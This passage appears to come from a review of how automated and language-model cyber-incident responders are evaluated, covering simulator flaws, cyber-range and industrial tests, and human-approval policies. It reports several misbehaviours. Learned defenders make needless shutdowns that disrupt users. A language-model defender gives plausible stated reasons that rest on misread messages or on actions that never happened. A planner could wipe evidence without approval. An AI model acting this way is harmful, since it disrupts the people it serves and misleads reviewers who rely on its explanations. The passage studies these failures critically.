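All the results come from one benchmark and two learned defenders. CAGE 2 can't have the same problem with dropped orders, because every action there takes one step. Other simulators may or may not have it. Rice and colleagues estimated the effect by removing the checks from two defenders that had them. They didn't run a defender built only on the documented observation, which is the kind most exposed to the problem.

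The supervisor was a script, and a person would act more slowly, see less and perhaps notice that orders were going missing. The precision figures broken down by evidence cover only KEEP and depend on how the researchers reconstructed its alerts. The researchers' records don't distinguish user-level from root access, so a Restore counts as correct even where a Remove would have been enough. Nobody asked incident responders to judge any of the actions.

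Nobody seems to have published a reply to the audit yet. Users had already asked the maintainers about parts of the problem in 2024, and the maintainers confirmed that the simulator ignores orders to a busy defender. In reply to a separate report about the penalty for using Restore, they wrote that they would probably leave the code alone and update the documentation, because changing the code would make it impossible to compare new defenders with old ones. That is a fair concern for a competition, but new defenders will probably go on training with the same penalty.

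## From simulator to real machines: a test on a Swedish cyber range

Rice and colleagues found the faults in CAGE 4 by checking which orders the simulator had carried out. A further check is possible on a cyber range, a test network of real or virtual machines that run actual attacks and responses, where an order can fail for reasons nobody programmed. In a paper published in September 2026, Nyberg and colleagues tested learned defenders on CRATE, a range the Swedish Defence Research Agency uses for military and national exercises. Their best learned defender beat a simple rule, but five people given the same task did far better than both. Against one of the two attackers, every automated defender scored worse than doing nothing.

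### The network and the value of its machines

The network has 37 virtual machines in four subnets. Its systems track maintenance, order spare parts, and store cost and salary data. Staff at the Swedish Defence Materiel Administration created the scenario and rated each type of machine from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. The priorities came from outside the research team, unlike the weights in the Kitware experiments.

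These ratings determine the defender's penalties. Once the attacker has full control of a machine, the defender loses points equal to that machine's confidentiality and integrity ratings at every step. If the defender switches a machine off, it loses points equal to the availability rating at every step, and if it blocks the machine's traffic, it loses half as many. The table shows the penalty per step for some of the machines.

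| Machine | Attacker in control | Switched off | Traffic blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll server or office computer | 7 | 5 | 2.5 |
| Mail server | 7 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Web server | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| File server | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Switching off the file server to prevent a breach loses as many points as the breach would. Needless shutdowns also lose many points, because the defenders had no command for turning a machine back on. They checked for new alerts every 30 seconds, which makes 240 steps in a two-hour episode. A defender that needlessly switched off an office computer at the start would lose 5 points per step, or 1,200 points in total.

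### What "inductive" means and how the defenders learned

An inductive defender learns rules about types of machine rather than particular machines, so it can still work on a network after machines are added or removed. Nyberg and Johnson (2025) describe the method in *Vejde*. The program stores the situation as a list of facts, for example that a host has an availability rating of 4 or that someone has tried to exploit it. It turns this list into a graph and uses a neural network to rate the possible actions, much as KEEP does in CAGE 4. Two office computers with the same facts and connections get the same ratings, whatever their names.

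According to *The MAL Simulator*, actions and data collection on the range were too slow for training, so the researchers trained two defenders in a simulator instead, for 2 million steps each, on 30 variants of the network. The attacker's starting point and search method changed between episodes.

One defender trained with perfect alerts and the other with noisy ones. With noise, each possible attack action had a 1% chance at each step of triggering an alert when it hadn't happened, and a 1% chance of triggering none when it had. The simulated networks had about 260 possible attack actions, so this defender saw around three false alerts at each step.

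Nyberg and colleagues tested whether the defenders could cope with a changed network by randomly removing machines from a group of three before each episode. The removals made no significant difference to any defender's score. But the test was easy, because the network stayed much the same and none of the three machines was on the more direct attacker's route.

### The attacks and the responses

The attacker was Lore, a program that chooses from a set of real attack techniques, which may fail. It started on a log server and ran in one of two configurations. The "guided" configuration kept to the fastest route to the payroll server, while the "exploratory" one chose its targets more randomly and had more techniques available. In about half the conditions, simulated staff exchanged emails, opened files and logged in to other machines, and a simulated administrator sometimes ran commands remotely.

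The defenders received alerts from Wazuh, a security program that collects logs and can run commands on machines. They could respond only by switching a machine off or blocking its traffic to other subnets, which are both forms of containment. They couldn't clean or rebuild a machine, so the test doesn't cover eradication or recovery.

The researchers compared the learned defenders with a rule that acted against anything named in an alert, and with doing nothing. They also gave the task to five people with experience in log analysis, who used Wazuh's dashboard and a web form with the same two commands. Three of them faced Guided and two faced Exploratory. The table shows the average cost per episode with simulated staff present. Lower is better.

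| Defender | Exploratory: breaches | Disruption | Total | Guided: breaches | Disruption | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doing nothing | 10,875 | 0 | 10,875 | 2,883 | 0 | 2,883 |
| Simple rule | 2,050 | 10,107 | 12,157 | 1,479 | 8,046 | 9,525 |
| Learned, perfect alerts | 1,815 | 12,456 | 14,270 | 1,435 | 11,770 | 13,205 |
| Learned, noisy alerts | 3,032 | 5,565 | 8,597 | 1,655 | 4,157 | 5,812 |
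| People | 1,806 | 1,069 | 2,875 | 2,141 | 815 | 2,956 |

Only the learned defender trained with noise was more efficient than the rule, although Nyberg and colleagues write in their abstract that the learned defenders were more efficient overall. The other learned defender did worse than the rule against both attackers, with and without staff. It also reacted to alerts on neighbouring machines, so it disrupted more of the network.

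The people were much better at ignoring false alerts. Against Exploratory, they kept breaches as low as the most aggressive learned defender did, with less than a tenth of the disruption.

Against Guided, doing nothing scored better than all the automated defenders and slightly better than two of the three people. Few responders would recommend leaving an intruder on a payroll server for two hours, so this ranking probably reflects the cost formula more than good conduct. Guided breaches few valuable machines, and the formula penalises shutdowns heavily.

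Small changes to the formula would alter the ranking. If breaches counted 10% more, the people would score better on average than doing nothing. For the defender trained with noise to do the same, breaches would have to count about 25% more without staff on the network, and about 3.4 times as much with staff. Nyberg and colleagues give a single figure of roughly 30%, which is close to the result without staff but far too low for a network with staff.

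### Where the range differed from the simulator

In the simulator, doing nothing was clearly the worst choice. *The MAL Simulator* reports that, with noisy alerts, doing nothing lost about 81,000 points per episode, compared with 60,000 to 62,500 for the rule and the two learned defenders. The simulated attackers searched the whole network and Guided did not, so the reversal isn't necessarily a fault in the simulator. But a developer who saw only the simulated results would have concluded that any of these defenders was better than none.

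False alerts were the biggest practical problem. The researchers estimated the chance of a false alert for each attack action at each step at 1.7% on a quiet network and 3.3% with staff at work, both higher than the 1% used in training. Against Guided, staff activity raised the automated defenders' costs by 80% to 109%, mostly through needless shutdowns. The cost of breaches also rose for two of the three defenders, perhaps because the attacker gained time while those defenders dealt with false alerts.

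One type of alert, about connections to other subnets, never reached the defenders because of a mistake in the software that translated Wazuh's alerts. The log server where the attacker started had no monitoring, also by mistake, so the defenders could neither see the attacker there nor remove it.

Commands sometimes failed too, for example because Wazuh's queue was full. The software treated every command as successful and deleted the machine from the defender's list of facts. If a later alert mentioned that machine, it returned to the list for only one step. A defender could therefore lose track of a compromised machine that was still running. The cost formula also counted the shutdown from the moment the defender sent the command, much as CAGE 4 penalises rebuilds that never happen.

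Some commands worked but had side effects. In an early version, blocking a machine's traffic also cut off its alerts, so the defender couldn't see what happened there. The researchers had planned a command for deleting user accounts, but the attacker mostly took over the root account, and deleting that broke the machine. The simulated staff turned machines back on after the defender had switched them off, until the researchers removed their ability to do so.

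For several rounds, a fault also kept the attacker from doing much, and the researchers mistakenly credited the defenders with stopping the attacker. They noticed the fault only when they compared the results with those of a defender that did nothing. After that, they ran the attacker alone at the start of each day to check that it worked.

### An industrial case: two water tanks

*Learning Intrusion Response Strategies for OT Systems* (Le and Stadler, 2026) tested learned defenders on a copy of an industrial control system. OT, or operational technology, is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes. The system has two simulated water tanks, a controller for each, and three computers that staff use to supervise them. All of these run in software containers that exchange real network traffic. The attacker tries to take over a supervisory computer and use it to tamper with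 the tanks.

The defender sees only counts of the packets sent between parts of the network. It can reset one computer, one tank's control process or the whole system. A reset reboots the component and gives it new login details and a new network address. The system then sends the new address to the machines that need it, so the supervisory computers don't lose contact with a controller after its reset.

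To make their simulator realistic, Le and Stadler recorded traffic on the copied system for 14 days, in 40,000 periods of 30 seconds. They estimate that a full model of how traffic depends on the system's state and the defender's action would need about 100 million periods, or some 95 years of recording. They therefore assumed that traffic depends only on what the attacker is doing, so the simulator leaves out any change in traffic that the defender causes by resetting a machine.

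The best defender tracked 500 guesses about the state of the system and trained in about an hour. On the copied system, its costs were higher than in the simulator but close to those of an idealised defender that could see everything. This result is more encouraging than the one from CRATE, but the test was easier. The network and the three attack strategies were the same in training and testing, and the simulator's observations came from recordings of the system used for the test.

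Le and Stadler acknowledge that their model gives every action an immediate effect, although real actions take different amounts of time. They also left out operational safety, which matters a great deal for conduct. The penalty for resetting the entire system is 12 points, while the penalty for one tampered tank is 10 points per 30-second period. The defender should therefore reset everything if doing so prevents even two periods of tampering and no action with a smaller penalty would prevent them. A plant operator would want to know whether it was safe to interrupt the process before resetting the system.

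### A framework for describing the gap

Twenty-five specialists from universities, companies and government met online in November 2025 to discuss what makes a good training environment for automated defenders. Hicks and colleagues published the results in April 2026. They divide the gap between a simulator and a real system into two parts.

The virtualisation gap is the difference between the simulated network and the real one, including its machines, users and attackers. The modelling gap comes from turning network defence into a learning problem. It has four parts:

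- **Sequence:** how the simulator's steps correspond to real time, in which users, attackers and defenders all act at once.
- **Observation:** whether the defender sees only what real monitoring tools could show it. The workshop's participants called anything more "magic" observations.
- **Action:** whether each command corresponds to something a defender could actually do, with realistic effects.
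- **Reward:** whether the points match the organisation's goals.

A range mainly narrows the virtualisation gap. CRATE had real operating systems and real alerts, but its defenders still had only two commands and a single cost formula. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) went further by training a defender for three days directly on a network of eight virtual machines, without a separate simulator. The defender lost points when it isolated or rebooted a machine in use, because users lost their sessions. It did better than a rule based on standard advice about decoys, but the attackers and users were still scripts.

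Hicks and colleagues advise researchers to repeat training several times with different random seeds and report confidence intervals. They also recommend examining which hosts the attacker reaches, how often, and where the defender acts, as well as the average reward. They want researchers to check simulated observations, actions and their effects against a more realistic system.

Following this advice would have exposed many of the problems in earlier studies, including KEEP's large differences between training runs. But neither the advice nor Rice and colleagues' checklist covers which actions a responder would approve of.

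### What Restore means on a real server

The framework helps to show how much the simulators compress into Restore. The table compares a real rebuild with the CAGE version.

| Part of the gap | On a real server | In CAGE 2 and CAGE 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Network and machines | The team reinstalls the system, closes the hole the attacker used, recovers data from a clean backup, changes passwords and reconnects the machines that depend on the server. | The host returns to a clean state. |
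| Users and attackers | Users lose their sessions and any work since the last backup. The attacker may notice and change tactics. | CAGE 2 has no users. In CAGE 4, users cannot work during the rebuild. The standard attackers do not change tactics. |
| Sequence | The work may take hours, and parts of it may wait for approval or for another team. | One step in CAGE 2, five in CAGE 4. |
| Observation | Monitoring of the server stops for a time. The team has to test the server and check for signs of the attacker. | The defender learns whether the action worked. |
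| Action | A command may get lost, a backup may be damaged, or the server may not start again. | Once the simulator accepts the order, the rebuild removes the intruder. |
| Reward | The harm depends on what the server does, who needs it that day and what evidence the rebuild destroys. | One point for any host, plus penalties in CAGE 4 when users cannot work. |

Timing is particularly hard to get right because no single step length suits both rebuilds and exploits. In CAGE 4, a rebuild takes five steps and an exploit takes four. If a real rebuild takes four hours, each step lasts 48 minutes and an exploit lasts more than three hours. If a step lasts 30 seconds, as it did on CRATE, an exploit takes a plausible two minutes, but a rebuild takes only two and a half.

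A defender trained with such short rebuilds will underestimate how long a server is out of use. Even when Nyberg and colleagues restored their whole network from a saved copy, they waited half an hour, or 60 of their steps, for it to settle before starting an episode.

None of these three experiments gave the defender a full rebuild. The reset in the water-tank system comes closest, because it changes login details and addresses, but it takes effect within one period and recovers no data. In Du and Kiekintveld's network, the defender can reboot a machine, which removes an intruder's programs from memory. But an attacker can also rewrite a script that the machine regularly runs with full privileges, and a reboot would leave that script in place.

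The value of the server is easier to represent. Hicks and colleagues warn against rewards that, like CAGE 2's penalty, treat restoring a user's machine and restoring an operational server as equivalent. The ratings used on CRATE partly avoid this, since the penalty for switching off a web server is less than half that for switching off the payroll server. But the ratings stay the same all day, and office computers have the same availability rating as the payroll server.

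### What a range can settle and what responders still have to judge

On a range, an evaluator can check whether a shutdown happened, which services it stopped, and whether the defender still received alerts. A simulator can show only the effects its designers included, and they would probably not have thought to include a firewall rule that silences the alarm system or staff who turn their computers back on.

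A range also lets people and programs do the same task with the same alerts and commands. On CRATE, people responded much more selectively than any automated defender, so poor alerts alone don't explain the defenders' needless shutdowns. Comparing the defenders with people gives stronger evidence about conduct than comparing them with a rule, although five people are too few for a firm conclusion. The participants also couldn't inspect a machine directly or use any response beyond the two commands.

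The comparison measures the effects of the people's choices but doesn't establish whether those choices were sound. Compared with Guided, they reduced losses from breaches by about a quarter and caused 815 points of disruption. Whether that trade-off was reasonable depends on the organisation's needs, and experienced responders would need to judge whether there was enough evidence for each shutdown.

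Nyberg and colleagues have published the data for such a review, including the alerts and the logs of the attacker and the simulated staff. Responders could use it to judge each shutdown by the evidence available at the time.

Responders would also have to decide which actions a defender may take without human approval. Mavroudis, Palmer and colleagues (2025), in *Guidelines for Applying RL and MARL in Cybersecurity Applications*, recommend a clear policy on permitted actions and note that a defender that only makes recommendations is easier for organisations to adopt. On a network like the one in CRATE, such a policy might let the defender block an office computer's traffic but require a person's approval before it switches off the payroll server.

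## Language-model responders judged against guidance and analysts' decisions

The test on the Swedish range did not show whether each shutdown was a sound decision. Language models, which are programs trained on large amounts of text, can answer questions in words, so an evaluator can compare their advice with written guidance or with what security analysts did, and can read their reasons. Each check measures something a simulator score misses. But researchers have mostly relied on their own idea of the right answer, or on records of what analysts happened to do.

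### Advice compared with guidance

*Bridging the First-Hour Gap* (Sleeba and Nath, 2026) considers how language models might advise police officers in the first hour after a cybercrime. An officer with little technical training may have minutes to decide whether to disconnect a computer, switch it off or leave it alone. Most of the paper surveys existing tools and tests, but Sleeba and Nath also ran a small demonstration. They asked DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, whether to shut down a computer that might have ransomware, which encrypts files so that the attacker can demand payment. They worded the question in several ways and published five of the answers.

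They compared these with their own statement that digital forensics requires not shutting the computer down immediately, because that may erase evidence and encryption keys held in memory.

| What the question said | DeepSeek's advice | Matches the stated answer |
|---|---|---|
| The user thinks the computer is infected. Can they turn it off? | Disconnect it from the network and shut it down | No |
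| The computer is infected. Can they turn it off? | Do not shut it down immediately | Yes |
| The user thinks ransomware is spreading. Can they shut it down immediately? | Turn it off immediately | No |
| The computer may be infected. Is turning it off immediately safe? | Turn it off | No |
| The computer may be infected. Is turning it off immediately unsafe? | Do not turn it off immediately | Yes |

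Three of the five answers contradict the stated one, but Sleeba and Nath selected the five from a larger set, so this isn't an error rate. The last two rows are the most worrying because they ask the same thing in opposite terms and DeepSeek said yes both times. An officer would have got opposite advice depending on whether they asked if shutting down was safe or unsafe.

The stated answer may not be the only right one. Sleeba and Nath themselves note that public advisories conflict, with some recommending an immediate shutdown to stop ransomware and others recommending that the victim isolate the machine before powering it down. DeepSeek's first answer follows the latter advice but counts as wrong. The third question also adds that the ransomware seems to be spreading, and a competent responder might accept the loss of evidence to stop it.

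An evaluator can test a model's consistency without deciding which advisory is right. The evaluator could ask the same question in 50 wordings and count how often the advice changes. They could also change a relevant fact, such as whether the machine can be disconnected, and check that the advice changes when it should.

Sleeba and Nath argue that existing tests of language models don't cover this kind of advice. In one benchmark they review, models scored 70 to 89% on security knowledge but succeeded in only 20 to 40% of complex, multi-step scenarios. Accuracy scores also treat all mistakes equally, although a single wrong command can permanently destroy evidence.

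For one reported response system, cybersecurity experts cross-checked an automated judge's grades on whether answers were relevant and grounded in the retrieved sources. An expert could give an answer full marks on both and still think it should not be carried out.

### Advice compared with analysts' decisions

Microsoft has instead used working analysts' decisions as its standard. *AI-Driven Guided Response for Security Operation Centers with Microsoft Copilot for Security* (Freitas and Gharib, 2024) describes a system that learns from the analysts who use Microsoft's security products. The system launched in April 2024. Other parts of Copilot for Security use language models, but this one uses random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees. The scoring method would work equally well for a language model's advice.

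The system groups related alerts into an incident. Analysts grade incidents as true positives (real attacks), false positives (false alarms) or benign positives (informational, with no attack). One model predicts the grade, and another predicts which of three actions an analyst took in response to an alert: containing a user account, isolating a device or stopping a virtual machine. Microsoft retrains both models weekly and tests them on 20% of the labelled data, which it keeps out of training.

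The table shows the test results for grades in one region.

| Analysts' grade | Predicted attack | Predicted benign | Predicted false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 929 | 170 | 50 |
| Benign | 62 | 4,748 | 45 |
| False alarm | 66 | 221 | 2,869 |

Precision here is the share of the model's predicted attacks that analysts had also graded as attacks. Recall is the share of the attacks identified by analysts that the model also found.

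precision = 929 / (929 + 62 + 66) ≈ 0.88

recall = 929 / (929 + 170 + 50) ≈ 0.81

The model mistook 220 of the 1,149 attacks for something else, or 19%. Freitas and Gharib write that it rarely makes this mistake and put the figure at 2.4%, which is the share of all 9,160 incidents. A security team would probably find the share of attacks more relevant.

Across 12 regions, precision averaged 0.87 and recall 0.86 over the three grades. In everyday use, the system shows a grade for only the 41% of incidents where its confidence is high enough that about 90% of grades are correct.

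The action model did even better, with an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.99. But Microsoft trained and tested it only on alerts where an analyst had taken one of the three actions, so it only had to predict which action the analyst chose, not whether to act at all. The test therefore could not have detected needless action, which was the main weakness of the defenders on the Swedish range.

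Suppose there are 100 alerts and analysts isolate a device for 10 of them. A model scored only on those 10 gets a perfect score if it makes the same choice each time. If it would also have isolated a device for 30 of the other 90 alerts, its precision over all 100 would be 10 / 40, or 25%. Freitas and Gharib acknowledge that analysts take no action on most alerts, and that their data therefore don't fully reflect a security team's work.

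### Whether analysts' past choices are a sound standard

Analysts' decisions have a big advantage over a simulator's reward because the people who made them were responsible for real networks and knew that a needless isolation would bring complaints. There are also many of them. Microsoft has published a dataset of a million graded incidents from 6,100 organisations, although only 26,000 of its alerts include a record of the action taken.

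But the analysts don't always agree on what the grades mean. About 81% of the model's mistakes in the region above involved the benign grade. Freitas and Gharib attribute this mainly to the lack of a standard definition of "benign". Usage differs between security teams and even within them, so a second analyst might have agreed with the model in some of these cases.

The opposite problem is harder to detect. If a busy team always dismisses an alert that occasionally signals a real intrusion, a model that learns to dismiss it will score well. The model's input also identifies the organisation each incident comes from, so that the model can adapt to each team's preferences. This is useful if a hospital has good reason not to isolate its devices, but the model can also learn a team's bad habits.

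Analysts may also have known things the data don't include. An analyst who called an administrator and learned that a suspicious login was routine maintenance made a sound decision, but the model receives only the login and the grade.

Freitas and Gharib also report that users responded positively to 89% of recommendations, measured by whether they confirmed or dismissed them. Those users had already seen the recommendation, so some may have accepted it because it was convenient. In a separate check using a sample of 1,000 incidents, Microsoft's security researchers judged 94% of the system's suggestions of similar past incidents to be relevant. They were judging whether two incidents were similar, which is easier than judging whether to isolate a server.

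In a stronger test, two analysts would independently choose a response from the evidence available at the time, without seeing the system's advice. If they agreed with each other 85% of the time, an evaluator could hardly fault a system for agreeing with either of them only that often. The evaluator would then examine the cases where the analysts agreed with each other but not with the system.

### Language models on CAGE 4 teams

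Castro, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models are Autonomous Cyber Defenders*, used language models to control defenders in CAGE 4. A program turned each observation into text, and the model returned an action and a reason for it. The prompt described the model as a cybersecurity expert defending a network and did not mention the score or that this was a simulation.

The researchers compared a team of five language-model defenders with a team that used KEEP, the learned defender that Rice and colleagues later audited. They also tried mixed teams, in which a language model guarded the three headquarters zones and KEEP guarded the rest. The defenders shared eight-bit messages that reported suspicious activity from other zones, how badly the sender's zone was compromised, and whether the sender was busy.

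The KEEP team scored an average of −493 across several attackers, while the team running GPT-4o-mini averaged −2,547. The language-model team also took 78 minutes to run an experiment that KEEP finished in 45 seconds. Against an attacker that concentrates on disrupting services, the language-model team scored worse than no defence. Castro and colleagues argue that the reward misrepresented the network's security here because it mostly penalises lost availability. They may be right, but that wouldn't show that their defenders kept the attacker out.

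The experiments ran for only two episodes each and used small models that newer ones have since overtaken. Prompt wording also seems to affect scores a lot. In an earlier trial with one language-model defender, GPT-4o-mini scored −2,888 with plain instructions and −3,810 when the prompt also gave it the role of an expert, although some of this difference could be chance.

The researchers then compared the actions of KEEP and o3-mini, the best-scoring language model in the mixed teams, in one episode each. KEEP mostly used Monitor, Sleep and Remove, while o3-mini mostly placed decoys and inspected hosts, and avoided Restore. The prompt may have produced much of o3-mini's seemingly more cautious style. It did not include Sleep or Monitor as options, so the model had to do something else on quiet steps. It also contained a warning that Restore and traffic blocking disrupt users.

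### What the stated reasons show

Castro and colleagues used software to sort the 499 explanations o3-mini gave in one episode into four groups with similar wording. GPT-4o summarised each group in a sentence, and the researchers wrote their own descriptions.

| Number of reasons | Situation | Typical response |
|---|---|---|
| 202 | Nothing suspicious | Place a decoy or inspect a host as a precaution |
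| 103 | Repeated minor alerts, or a warning from another defender | Inspect the host, or use Remove as a precaution |
| 93 | A decoy or an inspection had failed | Inspect the host to find out why |
| 101 | A decoy was still being set up | Inspect the host to check on it |

Castro and colleagues conclude that the defenders reason about security much as a team of human operators would. The groups are weak evidence for this because they show only what the defenders' reasons were about. No practitioner graded whether those reasons were good.

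The last group of reasons, checking that a decoy works, sounds diligent but can be misleading. Rice and colleagues pointed out that CAGE 4 drops orders to check a decoy while it is unfinished, so up to a fifth of the reasons may have justified inspections that never took place.

Some of the model's reasons were also based on false information. In several cases it misread a message, for example by attributing it to defender 4 when it came from defender 3. In others it changed the meaning of an action.

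Suppose defender 3 reports an intruder with full control of a machine, and the language model misattributes the report to defender 4. It blocks traffic from defender 4's zone. Its stated reason is that isolating a compromised zone will stop the intrusion from spreading. The block cuts off users in a healthy zone and leaves the intruder free to move, but a reviewer who read only the explanation would probably approve it.

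Even when the reason a language model gives for an action is accurate, it may have had little influence on the choice. A model can produce a plausible justification for many different actions, and a prompt that calls Restore disruptive supplies a reason to avoid it. An evaluator could test this by removing the fact that the reason cites and running the same step again. If the model's output cites a warning as the reason for blocking a zone, but the model blocks it just as often without the warning, something else probably led to the choice. The evaluator would have to repeat both versions many times, because the settings that Castro and colleagues used let the model's answers vary between runs.

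The reasons are still worth keeping, because the researchers found the misread messages by going through those reasons. A log of KEEP's actions would have given no sign of the misreadings.

### Checking a plan before carrying it out

Some recent systems test a language model's proposals before anyone acts on them. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*, trained a fairly small model on 68,000 examples of incidents and responses. At each step, the model proposes three actions and predicts how the recovery would unfold after each. The planner picks the action with the shortest predicted recovery.

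Recovery is complete when the planner has contained the attack, assessed its extent, preserved the evidence, evicted the attacker, hardened the system against a repeat and restored services. These six conditions cover much more of the written guidance than the CAGE rewards do.

The weakness is that the same model proposes the actions and predicts their effects, so it may repeat its own mistake. Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*, therefore added a rule for when the planner should hold back. It compares the predicted recovery times, T₁ to T_N, with their average, T̄, and calculates a consistency score:

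λ = exp(−(β / N) × sum of (Tᵢ − T̄)²)

The researchers used three proposals (N = 3) and set β to 0.9. If all three predictions are five more actions, λ is 1. If they are four, five and six, the squared differences from their mean add to 2 and λ is exp(−0.6), or about 0.55. The planner acts only if λ is above 0.9. Otherwise it asks for feedback, from a security expert or from a test on a virtual copy of the network, and proposes new actions.

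The threshold comes from 100 sets of proposals in which the action the planner would have chosen was useless. The researchers prove that the planner will go ahead with a useless action at most 5% of the time in similar cases. The proof doesn't cover incidents unlike those in the sample.

The predictions can also agree when the actions conflict. The planner might propose both wiping a server and copying its memory, and predict that five more actions would follow each. The consistency score would be a perfect 1, although wiping the server first would destroy the evidence that copying its memory is meant to save.

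In tests on 25 recorded incidents, the 2026 planner needed an average of 12.02 actions to recover, compared with 13.46 for the 2025 version and 16.21 for the best of three much larger language models. Holding back reduced the share of useless actions from 6% to 2%. The planner requested feedback an average of 2.24 times, and about half of these requests were unnecessary. The feedback included reasons why a proposal would or wouldn't work. The larger models apparently received none, so the feedback may account for some of the 2026 planner's lead over them.

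Hammar and colleagues wrote the correct response plans themselves, following standard procedures, because the original data contained none. In their published example, the plan for a server with ransomware is to disconnect it, look for other infected machines, copy the server's hard drive and then wipe it. This follows CISA's advice to investigate and collect evidence before eradication. But the condensed version of the plan doesn't mention copying the memory, which was Sleeba and Nath's main reason for leaving an infected computer switched on. Two research teams trying to follow good practice could therefore mark the same response differently.

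Hammar and colleagues (2025) advise that in most cases a person should check the planner's actions before execution. They leave tests with security operators to future work.

### Checking what an action did

*STAIR* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does most of its checking after the action. Before execution, the system confirms only that the chosen tool is available and that the instructions to it are valid. Afterwards, it runs tests hidden from the planner and labels the action effective, ineffective or high-risk. In training, it uses these labels to build a library of past cases that the planner can consult in later incidents.

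In one example, an attacker steals data by sending malicious queries to a website. The library includes a warning that shutting down the web service stopped an earlier attack but also cut off users. The planner blocks the malicious queries instead. In tests, the attack no longer works and the site is still up.

The researchers tested STAIR on 14 incidents kept out of training, using real software in containers. They then removed its main parts one after another. The incident record in the table is a running account of affected machines, attacks and responses.

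| Version | Recovery | Service continuity | Steps taken | Actions that made progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.91 | 1.00 | 18.6 | 34% |
| Without past cases | 0.79 | 0.70 | 16.6 | 34% |
| Also without the incident record | 0.63 | 1.00 | 10.8 | 38% |
| Also without response stages | 0.53 | 0.89 | 7.4 | 42% |

Using past cases seems to have prevented a good deal of harm, since service continuity fell from 1.00 to 0.70 without them. The share of useful actions, in the last column, can mislead as a measure of a defender. It rose as the responses got worse, because the simpler versions stopped sooner. About six actions per incident made progress in the full system, compared with about three in the simplest version. Inspections probably also count as making no progress, since the tests look for changes such as a deleted malicious file or a restored service.

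The step-by-step records show more about conduct than the final score does. In one incident, the simplest version deleted files before trying to preserve them, and stopped before it had finished checking the recovery. A responder would object to both, whatever the score.

Jiang and colleagues also ran STAIR in CAGE 4, where its average score was −4,313. Claude Code, a general-purpose AI agent running on the same language model, averaged −6,061. Each defender could make at most 25 decisions in 500 steps, so these scores can't be compared with those of KEEP or of Castro and colleagues' defenders.

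The labels depend on what the researchers thought to test, and a test run after the event cannot recover evidence that the defender has already deleted. Jiang and colleagues suggest that organisations let routine investigation run automatically and require a person's approval for operations that affect critical services. Under that rule, a planner could still wipe an ordinary office computer without approval, even if it held the only evidence of how the attacker got in.
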